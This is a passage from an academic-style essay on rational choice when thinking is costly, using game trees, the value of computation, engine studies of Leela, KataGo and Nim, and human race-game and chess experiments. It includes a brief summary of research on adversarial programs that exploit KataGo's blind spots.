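If the Xs are noisy estimates, the inequality shows that their maximum tends to be too high. If they are the true values of White's three lines, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the left side is 0.784 and the right side is 0.4. The highest honest credence, 0.4, is therefore too low a value for a player who will learn more before choosing.

In a deeper tree, the bias can change direction. Suppose that Black has three replies to each of White's three moves, and that all nine resulting positions give White a true chance of 0.5, with the same errors as before. Minimax assigns each of White's moves the lowest of its three estimates, which is usually 0.4. The highest of these three values is about 0.47 on average, so minimax underrates the position.

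The bias leads to worse choices when some moves are harder to judge than others. Suppose White has one familiar move, whose chance of winning she correctly estimates at 0.55, and ten obscure moves, each with a real chance of 0.5 that she estimates with an error of 0.1 in either direction. At least one obscure move will almost certainly look like 0.6. If she picks the move with the highest estimate, she will nearly always play an obscure one and reduce her chance of winning by five percentage points.

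She can avoid this by correcting each estimate for her record of errors before comparing them. Suppose that obscure moves really offer 0.4 or 0.6 equally often, and that her first impression is right three times in four. A move that looks like 0.6 then deserves a credence of

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

If the errors are independent, this is correct whether the move is the only one she considered or the best of ten. To make the correction, she needs to know how often she is wrong about positions of that kind.

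### Opponents who make mistakes

Minimax also depends on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the player. Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian call this the paranoid assumption in *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*, and they mention the natural objection that the opponent may be unable to identify that move.

In the game of 21, an expert who moves first loses against perfect play, but she beats the coin-tosser described earlier 63 times in 64. She should therefore pay up to £63 to play for a prize of £64.

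If an opponent can make mistakes, a player also has reason to prefer some losing moves to others, even though minimax gives them all the same value. Suppose White is in a lost position and can either play a quiet move, after which she expects Black to go wrong 30% of the time, or set a trap that only one reply refutes. If she thinks Black has a 60% chance of finding that reply, the trap has a 40% chance of working, so she should set it.

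In a game with draws, the payoffs matter too. If a draw is worth half a win, White should give up a certain draw for a theoretically lost position only if Black is more likely than not to make a mistake there and lose. If a draw is worth no more than a loss, as in the last round of some tournaments, any chance of winning from the lost position is better than the draw.

Haworth (2003), in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, considered a chess player who knows the true value of every position from an endgame database but still has to decide how to play against a fallible opponent. He defined a range of model opponents, from one who plays optimally to one who always chooses the worst move. A player can use these models to choose between theoretically equal moves. Reibman and Ballard, in *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, likewise used models of imperfect play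 to develop alternatives to minimax.

Researchers disagree about which of the classic rules is better suited to a fallible opponent. Pearl thought that minimax models such an opponent realistically, because it assumes that the opponent will share the player's mistaken estimates. Kaindl and colleagues think the product rule is better suited. In their example, as in the choice between C and D above, the product rule leads to a lost position because one of the opponent's replies would be a serious blunder. They describe the player as hoping for that blunder. The hope may be unreasonable, because the product rule does not model how often this opponent blunders. A player who has such a model can do better by weighting each reply by the probability that the opponent will choose it.

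Black's mistakes also change the worked example. If a wrong line after A still wins one time in five because Black fails to punish it, and a wrong line after B always loses, White needs a q of only about 0.10 to prefer A.

White should be careful about assuming that Black will miss something she has seen. If she found the refutation of her own trap in a minute, Black will probably find it too. Black's moves are also evidence about what Black has seen. Suppose a strong opponent leaves a queen where White can take it, and that White's initial credence that taking it loses is 0.1. She thinks this opponent would leave the queen there in 80% of the cases where taking it loses, but in only 2% of the others. By Bayes' rule, her credence that taking it loses should rise to

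(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.82

If she applied minimax to her original estimates, she would take the queen.

### What more thinking is worth

So far, q has been a fixed number, but White can often raise it by spending more time. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each piece of thinking as an action with its own expected value. The value of a computation is

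E[value of the move chosen afterwards] − value of the move preferred now − cost of the computation

The player should judge the value of both moves using what she will know after the computation. A computation can improve her choice by showing that another move is better than she thought or that her preferred move is worse. It is worth nothing if no possible result would change her move.

Suppose that White can analyse lines before choosing between A and B but not afterwards, and that a win pays £100. At present she prefers B, which is worth £55. If she analyses one of the lines after A, there is a 0.4 chance that she will find a win. Otherwise, she can still play B. Her prospects become

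0.4 × £100 + 0.6 × £55 = £73

The analysis is therefore worth £18 before subtracting its cost. If she did the same analysis after playing A, her position would be worth only £64, because she could no longer fall back on B. Analysing the line after B first is also worth £18, because if that line loses, she can switch to A and still have a 0.4 chance of winning.

The stopping rule is to keep computing as long as some available computation has a positive value, and then play the move that looks best. Suppose analysing a line costs £5, and White begins with the lines after A. She should stop as soon as she finds a win. If the first line loses, analysing the second is again worth £18 before its cost, as is analysing the third if the second loses. If all three lose, she should play B without analysing it, because she has no better move to switch to. This plan raises her chance of winning from 0.55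 to about 0.90. On average she analyses 1.96 lines, which costs £9.80, and her expected payoff before costs rises by £35.28.

The rule can make her stop too early if she considers only one computation at a time. Suppose Black has three defences to a line after A, White's credence that each fails is 0.737, and the line wins only if all three fail. The credence that it wins is 0.737³, or about 0.4, as before. Refuting one defence raises this only to 0.54, which is still below 0.55, and finding that a defence works lowers it to 0. White would play B in either case, so analysing any one defence is worth nothing, but analysing all three is worth £18. Russell and Wefald recognised that looking one step ahead was an approximation, and adopted it because evaluating every possible sequence of computations would itself take too long.

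### Deciding how long to decide

Working out that a computation is worth £18 also takes time, which leads back to the regress that Elga and Rayo faced.

In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes the regress of deliberating about how to deliberate as an endless series of decision problems. The first is which action to take. The second adds the option of deliberating in different ways before acting, the third adds ways of choosing how to deliberate, and so on. It is then unclear which problem the agent faces, whether it has a solution, and whether anyone with limited abilities could face such a problem.

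One way to answer is to judge the action by the thinking that produced it. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Others have extended this view to the whole series of problems. Barton Lipman, for example, showed in 1991 that the series can converge to a limit that contains every option, including every way of deliberating. The best option in the limit then determines what is rational at each level below.

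Thorstad objects that this gives the same verdict on a habit of thought and on the beliefs and bets that result from it, even when they deserve different verdicts. In a well-known puzzle he uses, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. It may be sensible to trust quick answers most of the time, because checking them all would take too much effort. But the belief that the ball costs 10 cents is still irrational, and so is a bet based on it.

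Other answers lower the standard, so that an action is rational if it is good enough. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that at some level one should simply stop deliberating and act satisfactorily. Thorstad replies that an action taken without further thought may not be satisfactory. An agent who looks for a satisfactory option must also decide what counts as satisfactory and in what order to consider the options, so the regress continues. The lower standard also permits too much. Someone selling a house could refuse a higher price that involved no extra risk or delay because a lower price was good enough.

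Thorstad's own answer, which he calls level separation, is to judge each level directly. A move is rational if no other move has higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way has higher expected utility, after accounting for the time and effort it takes. People face a problem only at levels where they have options they can choose, which may be just the first few. At a higher level, the best option may be to do nothing. Each problem can be solved separately, so no one has to reach the end of the series before acting.

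It also helps that each higher level usually offers less to gain, as Thorstad notes, while the effort of thinking about it rises quickly. Suppose analysing a line is worth £18 to White, and she thinks it equally likely to cost £16 or £22. The expected cost is £19, so she should skip the analysis. Finding out the cost first would gain her £2 if it turned out to be £16 and nothing if it were £22. That is worth £1 on average, so she should not bother if finding out takes any real effort.

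Under level separation, a player can think for exactly as long as she should and still make an irrational move. Followers of Simon may find it pointless to call the move irrational, since no way of thinking that was worth the time and effort would have led her to a better one. Thorstad can reply that people usually withdraw their mistakes when shown them. A chess player who is shown the refutation of her move says she was short of time, which defends how she thought but not the move. She still needs to estimate what her thinking will achieve, because level separation does not determine how long she should think.

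### Cutting the tree short

The economist Peter Hammond also treats the agent's limits as limits on how she thinks about a problem. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026), an agent simplifies her problem until she can solve it exactly. He argues that it makes sense for her to settle for a good-enough level of detail, but that she should then choose the best option within the simplified problem.

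A decision tree has points where the agent chooses and points where chance or unknown facts determine what happens next. If the tree is complete, the agent can use backward induction, valuing each uncertain point at the probability-weighted average of what may follow. Hammond *truncates* the tree by removing everything beyond certain points and gives each of those points a *subjective evaluation*, a number that estimates how good it would be to reach it. The agent can then work backward from these numbers as before, and Hammond shows that the standard arguments for maximising expected utility still apply.

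The agent uses this tree for only one decision. Hammond describes a cycle:

1. After making a decision, remove the parts of the tree that can no longer be reached.
2. Use the time and attention this frees to add detail to what remains.
3. Make the best decision at the start of the new tree, and repeat.

The second step is easy to neglect. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move in a game against the program Deep Fritz. He said he had first calculated the line five moves earlier and had rechecked it after every move. Hammond thinks Kramnik had become fixed on his earlier plan and did not revise his model of the game to fit the position on the board.

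Truncation does not specify what the number at a cut should measure. Hammond defines it as an estimate of the value that a full analysis of the missing part would have given. In the worked example, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a full analysis after A would give 1 if any of the three lines wins. White's estimate would therefore be 0.784, and she would play A even if she had no hope of finding the right line. Taken literally, this definition uses the credence that a win exists, when the calculation needs White's own chance of winning. Elsewhere, Hammond writes that what matters is the expected value of a decision as it will eventually turn out. Using that value would give the right number, 0.4 + 0.384q.

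One of the methods he recommends for finding these numbers can err in the other direction. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program plays many simulated games from a position, choosing moves partly at random, and averages the results. If the simulations picked among the three lines after A at random and played well from then on, White should expect an average score of 0.4, which is her chance if q is 0. Hennig et al., in *Coherent Inference on Optimal Play in Game Trees*, address this problem with a statistical model that uses the results of random games to infer a position's value under best play. That would bring the estimate closer to a perfect player's value, but that value is too high for White.

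A cut can also hide possibilities the agent has never thought of. Hammond illustrates this with the sailors in Homer who passed near the Sirens' island because it was the shorter way home. Their tree had branches for arriving early and arriving late, but none for being lured to their deaths. He calls a tree *enlivened* when it grows to include possibilities like this. An agent who expects her tree to grow has reason to value moves that keep her options open. In the worked example, A keeps three lines open, but this is an advantage only if White later learns something that helps her choose among them.

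Hammond acknowledges that his theory does not ensure the numbers at the cuts are justified. White could give B a value of 0.9 because she likes how it looks, and playing B would then be rational in his sense. To find out whether her numbers are justified, she would have to compare them with results of games played from similar positions.

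## Experiments with game-playing programs

Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, so researchers usually cannot tell whether a program's estimate was right. But in solved games and endgames, they can check how well programs choose when the programs cannot work out the whole answer.

### How an engine arrives at a win probability

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free chess program modelled on AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017. Like AlphaZero, it learned from games that the program played against itself. Its core is a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers that training tunes. For any position, the network produces two outputs:

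- The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, which is higher for moves that look promising.
- The *value* predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win).

Adding 1 to the value and halving the total gives an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Engines often display this as a win probability, so a value of 0.588 becomes 79.4%.

The engine refines these first impressions with a form of Monte Carlo tree search in which the network's value replaces the random games described earlier. Each *simulation* has three steps:

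1. From the position on the board, follow the move with the highest Q + U. Do the same at each later position until the search reaches a new one.
2. Evaluate the new position with the network.
3. Add this value to the running average of every move on the path, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves.

Q is a move's average so far, and U is a bonus that directs the search towards neglected moves:

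U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have tried any move from the same position, and c is a constant. After a set number of simulations, the engine plays the move it has tried most often.

In an example from *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022), White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. Leela's policy gave the sacrifice a probability of 16%, compared with 61% for a knight move. The search turned to the sacrifice after examining 11 positions and found the checkmate after 15.

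Leela's network is trained on self-play, so its evaluation of a position predicts how often the program would beat a copy of itself from similar positions. This is closer to the program's own chance of winning than to the credence that a winning strategy exists. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) instead describes the evaluation as a prediction of the result under optimal play.

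The success of such programs shows that their estimates help to achieve a high expected score, but it cannot show that rationality requires maximising expected value. Their designers chose the expected score as the target and judged the programs by their average results over many games.

### Endgames with known answers

Tablebases are databases that record the true values of solved chess endings. Programs usually compute these values by backward induction, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains.

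Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, including the kings. They used only positions in which the choice of move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared a barely trained network with a strong one from 2021:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
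|---|---|---|
| barely trained | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| strong | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strong network with search made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, although 400 simulations cover only a tiny part of most of these endgames. A program can therefore play very well by using estimates of mathematical facts it has not proved.

The estimates were less reliable where the network probably had less experience. In queen-versus-rook endings, the network without search made more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate was rare. Search also sometimes replaced a correct first choice with a mistake. In one pawn ending, the policy slightly preferred the winning pawn move, but the value network overrated a king move that only draws. Leela chose the king move in searches of up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the winning move only after about 2,700.

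Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, added a second engine, Stockfish, and a sample of five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Some of these mistakes would surprise a human player. With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came when White was attacking the pawn. However, Stockfish made only 2,388 mistakes in more than 930,000 positions of this ending, and in other endings a search of 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' errors.

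These studies do not show that the engines' probabilities are calibrated, meaning that positions rated at 70% produce an average score of 70%. An engine can find the right move even if its probabilities are badly wrong, as long as it ranks the moves correctly. Haque and colleagues counted mistaken moves and left the accuracy of the value estimates for future work.

### When more search makes choices worse

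In the early 1980s, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which searching deeper with minimax led to worse decisions. This is called lookahead pathology.

Searching deeper can make a program less accurate. Suppose a program evaluates any position correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and White is winning whichever of three replies Black chooses. If the program evaluates the current position directly, it is right with probability 0.9. If it searches one move deeper and applies minimax, it must evaluate all three resulting positions correctly, which has probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. If Black instead has exactly one winning reply, the deeper search raises the program's accuracy, but only to about 0.92.

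Real games mostly avoid this problem because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found the problem strongest when positions have many legal moves, neighbouring positions differ in value and the program's evaluations are coarse. It also appeared in certain chess endgames and in variants of the board game Kalah.

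Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same weakness. They generated games with a *critical rate*, the probability that any move other than one designated winning move turns a won position into a lost one. At a critical rate of 0, no move is a mistake, and at 1, every won position has exactly one winning move.

Suppose the critical rate is 1 and each position has two legal moves. White has one winning move and one losing move. As the search looks further ahead, the positions after the two moves become harder to tell apart:

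| Moves after White's choice | Positions won for White after the right move | Positions won for White after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% |

The gap halves with each extra move. Each extra move also doubles the number of positions to average, but this reduces the random error in the average by only about 30% if the errors are independent. A program that averages a whole layer of positions can therefore choose worse moves when it uses a deeper layer.

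For each combination of settings, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games and ran searches of between 10 and 100,000 simulations. They drew the evaluations at random from the distribution of Stockfish's real evaluations. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse choices regardless of the other settings. At 0.9, the effect was clearest when there were many legal moves and the search spread its simulations evenly. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

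Nguyen and Ramanujan estimate that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9, but they leave open whether the pathology they found occurs outside artificial games. Search greatly reduced Leela's mistakes in the tablebase tests, so a high critical rate does not by itself make search harmful in a real game.

Experiments with Go show that longer searches can worsen play in a real game too, though perhaps for other reasons. In Go, players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a solver that plays certain endgames perfectly. On 22 difficult problems, KataGo's strong network chose a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 simulations. As the search grew to 102,400 simulations, the success rate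 first rose and then fell.

In one problem, the only winning move never had an estimated win rate above 0.4, and after 25,600 simulations nearly all the search went to a losing move. In another, KataGo found a winning move with a short search but switched to a losing one in a longer search. Losing moves kept high estimated win rates throughout.

KataGo did better on 126 easier positions, where it chose correctly 98.3% of the time with 100 simulations. But when it played such positions out against the solver, with 500 simulations per move, it kept the win in only 90.8% of games. Even a small error rate per move can noticeably lower the chance of winning the whole game, because a player who is right 98.3% of the time at each of six independent decisions gets all six right only about 90% of the time.

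### A short winning strategy that self-play misses

Nim is much simpler than chess or Go. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find a winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the columns look like this:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
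|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eights and ones columns have odd totals. Removing the whole heap of 9 makes every column even, so that move wins. The opponent's next move will make at least one column odd, and the first player can then make them all even again.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026) announced the study's publication in the journal *Machine Learning*. The programs' value networks had to say whether the player to move was winning:

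| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network | Positions the player to move can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 94% |

The last column, which follows from the winning strategy, shows that always answering "win" would score 90% with five heaps, so the network's 90% is weak evidence that it learned much. On a representative sample of seven-heap positions, always answering "win" would score far above 50%, which Zhou and Riis treat as the level of random guessing.

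The self-play target may partly explain this gap. Each training game has one winner and one loser, so if both sides play badly, about half the positions are labeled "win". An estimate near 50% can then fairly measure the program's chance of beating a copy of itself, even though the player to move nearly always has a winning strategy.

In the five-heap starting position, the policy gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9, it gave 97.4% to taking 8. The value network correctly rated taking 8 as a loss. Even so, the search spent only about 0.0002% of its more than 4 million simulations on the winning move. With seven heaps, the policy treated almost all opening moves as equally promising. A similar search spent only about 1% of its simulations on each of two winning moves, taking 7 from the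 heap of 11 and taking 11 from the heap of 13.

Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty to *parity*, whether a total is odd or even. In chess, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a good guess about who is ahead. In Nim, changing one counter can change who wins, so a partial view may give no useful information.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with tables that stored a separate entry for each position, and the policy became about twice as accurate. In the other, players could take counters only from their own heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The same kind of network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

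Their results leave open whether a self-play program can learn Nim. They used one kind of network, which read the heaps in order even though the order does not matter, and they acknowledge that other designs might do better.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) describes several ways around the problem, including giving the network recent positions. Suppose the heaps are 1, 3, 5 and 7, where every column is even, and the opponent reduces the 7 to 4. That changes the twos and ones columns, and the player can make both even again by removing the heap of 3, without adding up all the columns. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* reports that a network given only the current position stays near chance, while one also given the previous position can learn this rule. Like the second player's replies in the game of 21, this shortcut works only if the player has already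 reached a winning pattern.

### Opponents that look for errors

A program may estimate its chances of winning well on average and still lose to an opponent who steers the game towards positions the program misjudges. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The new program could query KataGo's network during training, but had to win with ordinary legal moves.

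The attacking program got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. The attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games against a version of KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, which Wang and colleagues estimated was already much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move.

The attacker beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost even to amateurs. A program's chance of winning therefore depends on the particular opponent, and a single measure of general strength can be badly misleading. Human experts also learned to use the attack without a computer's help.

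KataGo's developer later added examples of such attacks to its training, which reduced the weakness but did not remove it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that new versions of the attack still won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version. Another beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move.

Chess puzzles expose similar blind spots. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a position in which Black could force checkmate. After examining 60 million positions, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at about 5%. It had used 92.5% of its search on one wrong move and 7.4% on the first move of the checkmate, which requires Black to sacrifice a piece when already behind. Zhou and Riis describe another forced checkmate that Leela missed after searching more than a million positions. They say traditional chess engines, which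 examine the alternatives more evenly, would usually find it almost at once.

Calibration on ordinary games would not have protected these programs. Even if KataGo scored 90% on average from positions it rated at 90%, an opponent could seek out the positions where its estimate was wrong. Someone facing an unfamiliar mathematical problem has a similar reason for caution, because a good record on other problems may be a poor guide to this one.

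### Winning from a lost position

In an odds game, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. Nobody has proved that a player who starts without a rook loses against perfect play, but few chess players doubt it. If they are right, Leela's chances depend entirely on reaching positions that a human will misplay.

In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem faced Leela at rook odds, meaning that Leela started each game without one of its rooks. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Their average rating was 2166, and the strongest was an international master, the title below grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a score of 71%. Every player who beat Leela did so with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another engine, while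 some players lost with 90–92%.

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often has to worsen its position further, for example by sacrificing more pawns, to give the opponent more chances to go wrong. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes a very large improvement to a network specialised for knight odds. Using that network, Leela won six games against Awonder Liang, drew seven and lost one.

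In 2026, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score against the chess program Leela in 30 consecutive fast games. Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 games by masters and grandmasters, played with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players, made a winning score, by 20 to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

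Extra time helped the humans considerably. In fast rook-odds games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. Its performance rating in Jerusalem was only 2321. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin led a slow match at knight odds by 4 to 3 with one game left, according to a forum post quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

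The Leela project ran most of these events and reported its own results. The 31 slow games are also a small sample, and 12 of the 17 rook-odds players in Jerusalem were aged 12 to 23, so many may have been stronger than their ratings. The results still show that a program can score well against strong players from positions that are almost certainly lost.

They also show a weakness in how Leela models its opponents. It plays as though they were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening goes well for the human, it often allows an early draw by repeating moves. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones tend to play on. Leela might score more on average against weaker players by avoiding the repetition.

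## Experiments with human players

Most of the people who lost to Leela after starting with an extra rook almost certainly had a winning strategy and failed to find it. Economists have studied the same failure in race games like the game of 21, where the researchers know the right move at every point. Others have looked for it in records of millions of chess games.

### Learning to win a race

Dufwenberg and colleagues chose the game of 21 because people can solve it but mostly fail at first. They wanted to know whether people play better once they realize that a solution may exist. Some participants started with a race to 6, where leaving multiples of 3 also wins but takes only two steps, while others started with the race to 21.

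Second players made no mistakes in 49 of the 179 games to 21 (27%). The share was 37% among those who had started with the short race and 21% among the rest. Among players who seemed to have found the strategy, those who had started with the short race found it sooner. Even in their first game, players who started with the long race did better than the coin-tosser described earlier would have.

Dufwenberg and colleagues distinguish realising that the game may have a solution, which prompts a search, from finding it. This is close to the difference between knowing that some strategy wins and knowing which one does.

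Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010), in *Experience and insight in the Race game*, followed the discovery step by step. In their main game, a marker starts on 1, players take turns moving it forward by 1, 2 or 3, and whoever reaches 15 wins. The winning strategy is to move to 3, 7 and 11. They had 72 people play 20 rounds in fixed pairs. Whoever won more rounds received $20 and the other player nothing, while a tie paid $4 each. An error was any move that gave away a winning position:

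| Marker's position | Winning move | Errors in rounds 1–10 | Errors in rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | to 3 | 52% | 12% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | to 7 | 34% | 4% |
| 8, 9 or 10 | to 11 | 9% | under 1% |
| 12, 13 or 14 | to 15 | 0% | 0% |

Of the players' first moves, 59% were errors, compared with about two-thirds for a player moving at random. In the last round, the 72 players together made one error in 145 moves from winning positions. Afterwards, all of them described the winning strategy in writing.

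To find out how people reasoned, Gneezy and colleagues asked another 16 players to think aloud over ten rounds. One worked backwards from 15 before making a move. The others said they were making their first move to see what would happen. Several tried to reason forwards from the start, but there were too many lines of play to follow, so they ignored some. They often assumed that the opponent would make the reply that let them win. This departs from expected-value reasoning, which weights each reply by its probability, whether or not it helps the player.

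Players first worked out the position at 11, where every move allows the opponent to reach 15. Ten of the 16 recognised this in the first round. They then worked back to 7 and, usually several rounds later, to 3. Four people never got back to 3.

Players who had found the strategy still went through the whole chain again in every round instead of relying on their earlier conclusion that 11 was lost. In the main group, players who no longer made mistakes took an average of 4.0 seconds to move from 12, 13 or 14, 6.6 seconds from 8, 9 or 10, and 8.2 seconds from 7. Gneezy and colleagues think the players were not completely sure of their earlier conclusions and wanted to check them. If so, they were still slightly uncertain about a fact they had already worked out, which the standard model does not allow.

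The players had also learned more than a list of numbers. Of the 72 players, 52 then played a race to 17 with moves of up to 4, where the positions to reach are 2, 7 and 12. Random moves would be wrong three times in four, but in the first five rounds players made errors on only 33% of their moves from the first group of winning positions. Nobody made an error after the sixth round.

The early errors in the first game may have been reasonable, because losing one round in 20 matters little and playing to the end is an easy way to learn how the game works. It also makes sense that players thought longer in losing positions (9.2 seconds on average) than in winning ones (6.7 seconds), even though no move from a losing position can force a win. The extra thought would be wasted in a single game against an expert, but it can help over 20 rounds, because a player who works out why 11 is a losing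 position can use that in later rounds.

### Chess players in a race to 100

Chess players have years of practice at working out what follows from a move. For *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) recruited 206 of them at two American tournaments, including 26 grandmasters. Each pair played two versions of a race to 100, once each, with $10 for the winner. In one, players took turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, so the second player could win by always leaving a multiple of 10. In the other, they could add 1 to 10, and the first player could win by starting with 1 and then leaving 12, 23, 34 and so on to 89.

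In the race with steps of up to 9, 57% of pairs had a player who reached 10 and made no mistakes from then on. In the race with steps of up to 10, only 13% had a player who opened with 1 and made no mistakes. A player choosing at random would open with 1 in 10% of games, so few of the first players can have worked out the strategy in advance. Nearly two-thirds of these games remained unsolved until a player reached 78 or later. About a quarter of the players who had a chance to reach 89 missed it, although a player who reaches 89 can always win.

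Grandmasters took their first chance to reach 10 half the time, compared with 39% for all players. Only 15 of the 206 made the right move at every opportunity in both races.

The same reasoning solves both races, so the difference between them needs another explanation. Levitt and colleagues suggest that players can easily notice when an opponent keeps leaving 70, 80 and 90, while 67, 78 and 89 do not look like a pattern. Round numbers may also attract players who have not worked anything out. If so, the 57% figure overstates how many people reasoned back from 100.

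Playing the easier race first helped with the harder one. Nearly 30% of pairs who started with the race with steps of up to 9 solved the other race by 12, about twice the share among pairs who played in the opposite order. Chess skill helped much less than one might expect. Gneezy and colleagues' players, with no special training, all learned their race within 20 rounds, although it was much shorter.

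### Errors in real chess games

Chess games provide far more data than a laboratory can, but researchers need a way to tell which moves are mistakes. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) took positions with only a few pieces from databases of millions of recorded games and checked the players' moves against endgame tablebases. Amateurs often make mistakes in such positions, and even the world's best players make some.

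A tablebase can identify an error without relying on an engine's evaluation, but a low error rate may reflect an easy position more than good reasoning. A player who picks moves at random will blunder 10% of the time if nine of ten legal moves keep the win, and 90% of the time if only one does.

In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2026) asked whether chess players choose the best move they can see or satisfice, meaning they accept the first move that seems good enough. In their model, players judge complex moves less accurately than simple ones. Salant and Spenkuch measured a move's complexity by how many moves the winning side would then need to force checkmate if the other side delayed it as long as possible.

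The two ways of choosing can lead to different moves. Suppose a player has three moves, A, B and C, each with a real 0.8 chance of winning. She judges A and B correctly, but C is complex, so she judges it at 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half. If she picks the move with the highest estimate, she will play C half the time, whenever she overrates it. If she instead considers the moves in random order and takes the first that she judges to be at least 0.75, she will play C only when she considers it first and overrates it, which happens one time in six.

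*Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess* (2022), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes results from 227 million online moves. Players chose optimal moves less often when those moves were more complex. Players would do this if they satisficed, that is, settled for a move that was good enough.

However, players trying to maximise their own chance of winning would also prefer simple wins. Suppose that a player throws away a win on 2% of her moves. Her chance of completing a win that takes five accurate moves is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, but her chance of completing one that takes 40 is about 45%. The moves leading to these wins have the same true value, yet she has good reason to choose the quicker win. A preference for simple wins is therefore weak evidence of satisficing on its own. Salant and Spenkuch's stronger argument is that the data also support their model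 where its predictions differ from those of maximisation models. They conclude that highly experienced players satisfice.

The 2026 preprint *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* reports that human results are consistently skewed in some chess positions that engines assess as equal. This is more evidence that a person's chances in a position can differ from its value.

### How long people think

If people follow the expected-value account, they should think longer when thinking is more likely to improve their choice. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) tested this with records of online games.

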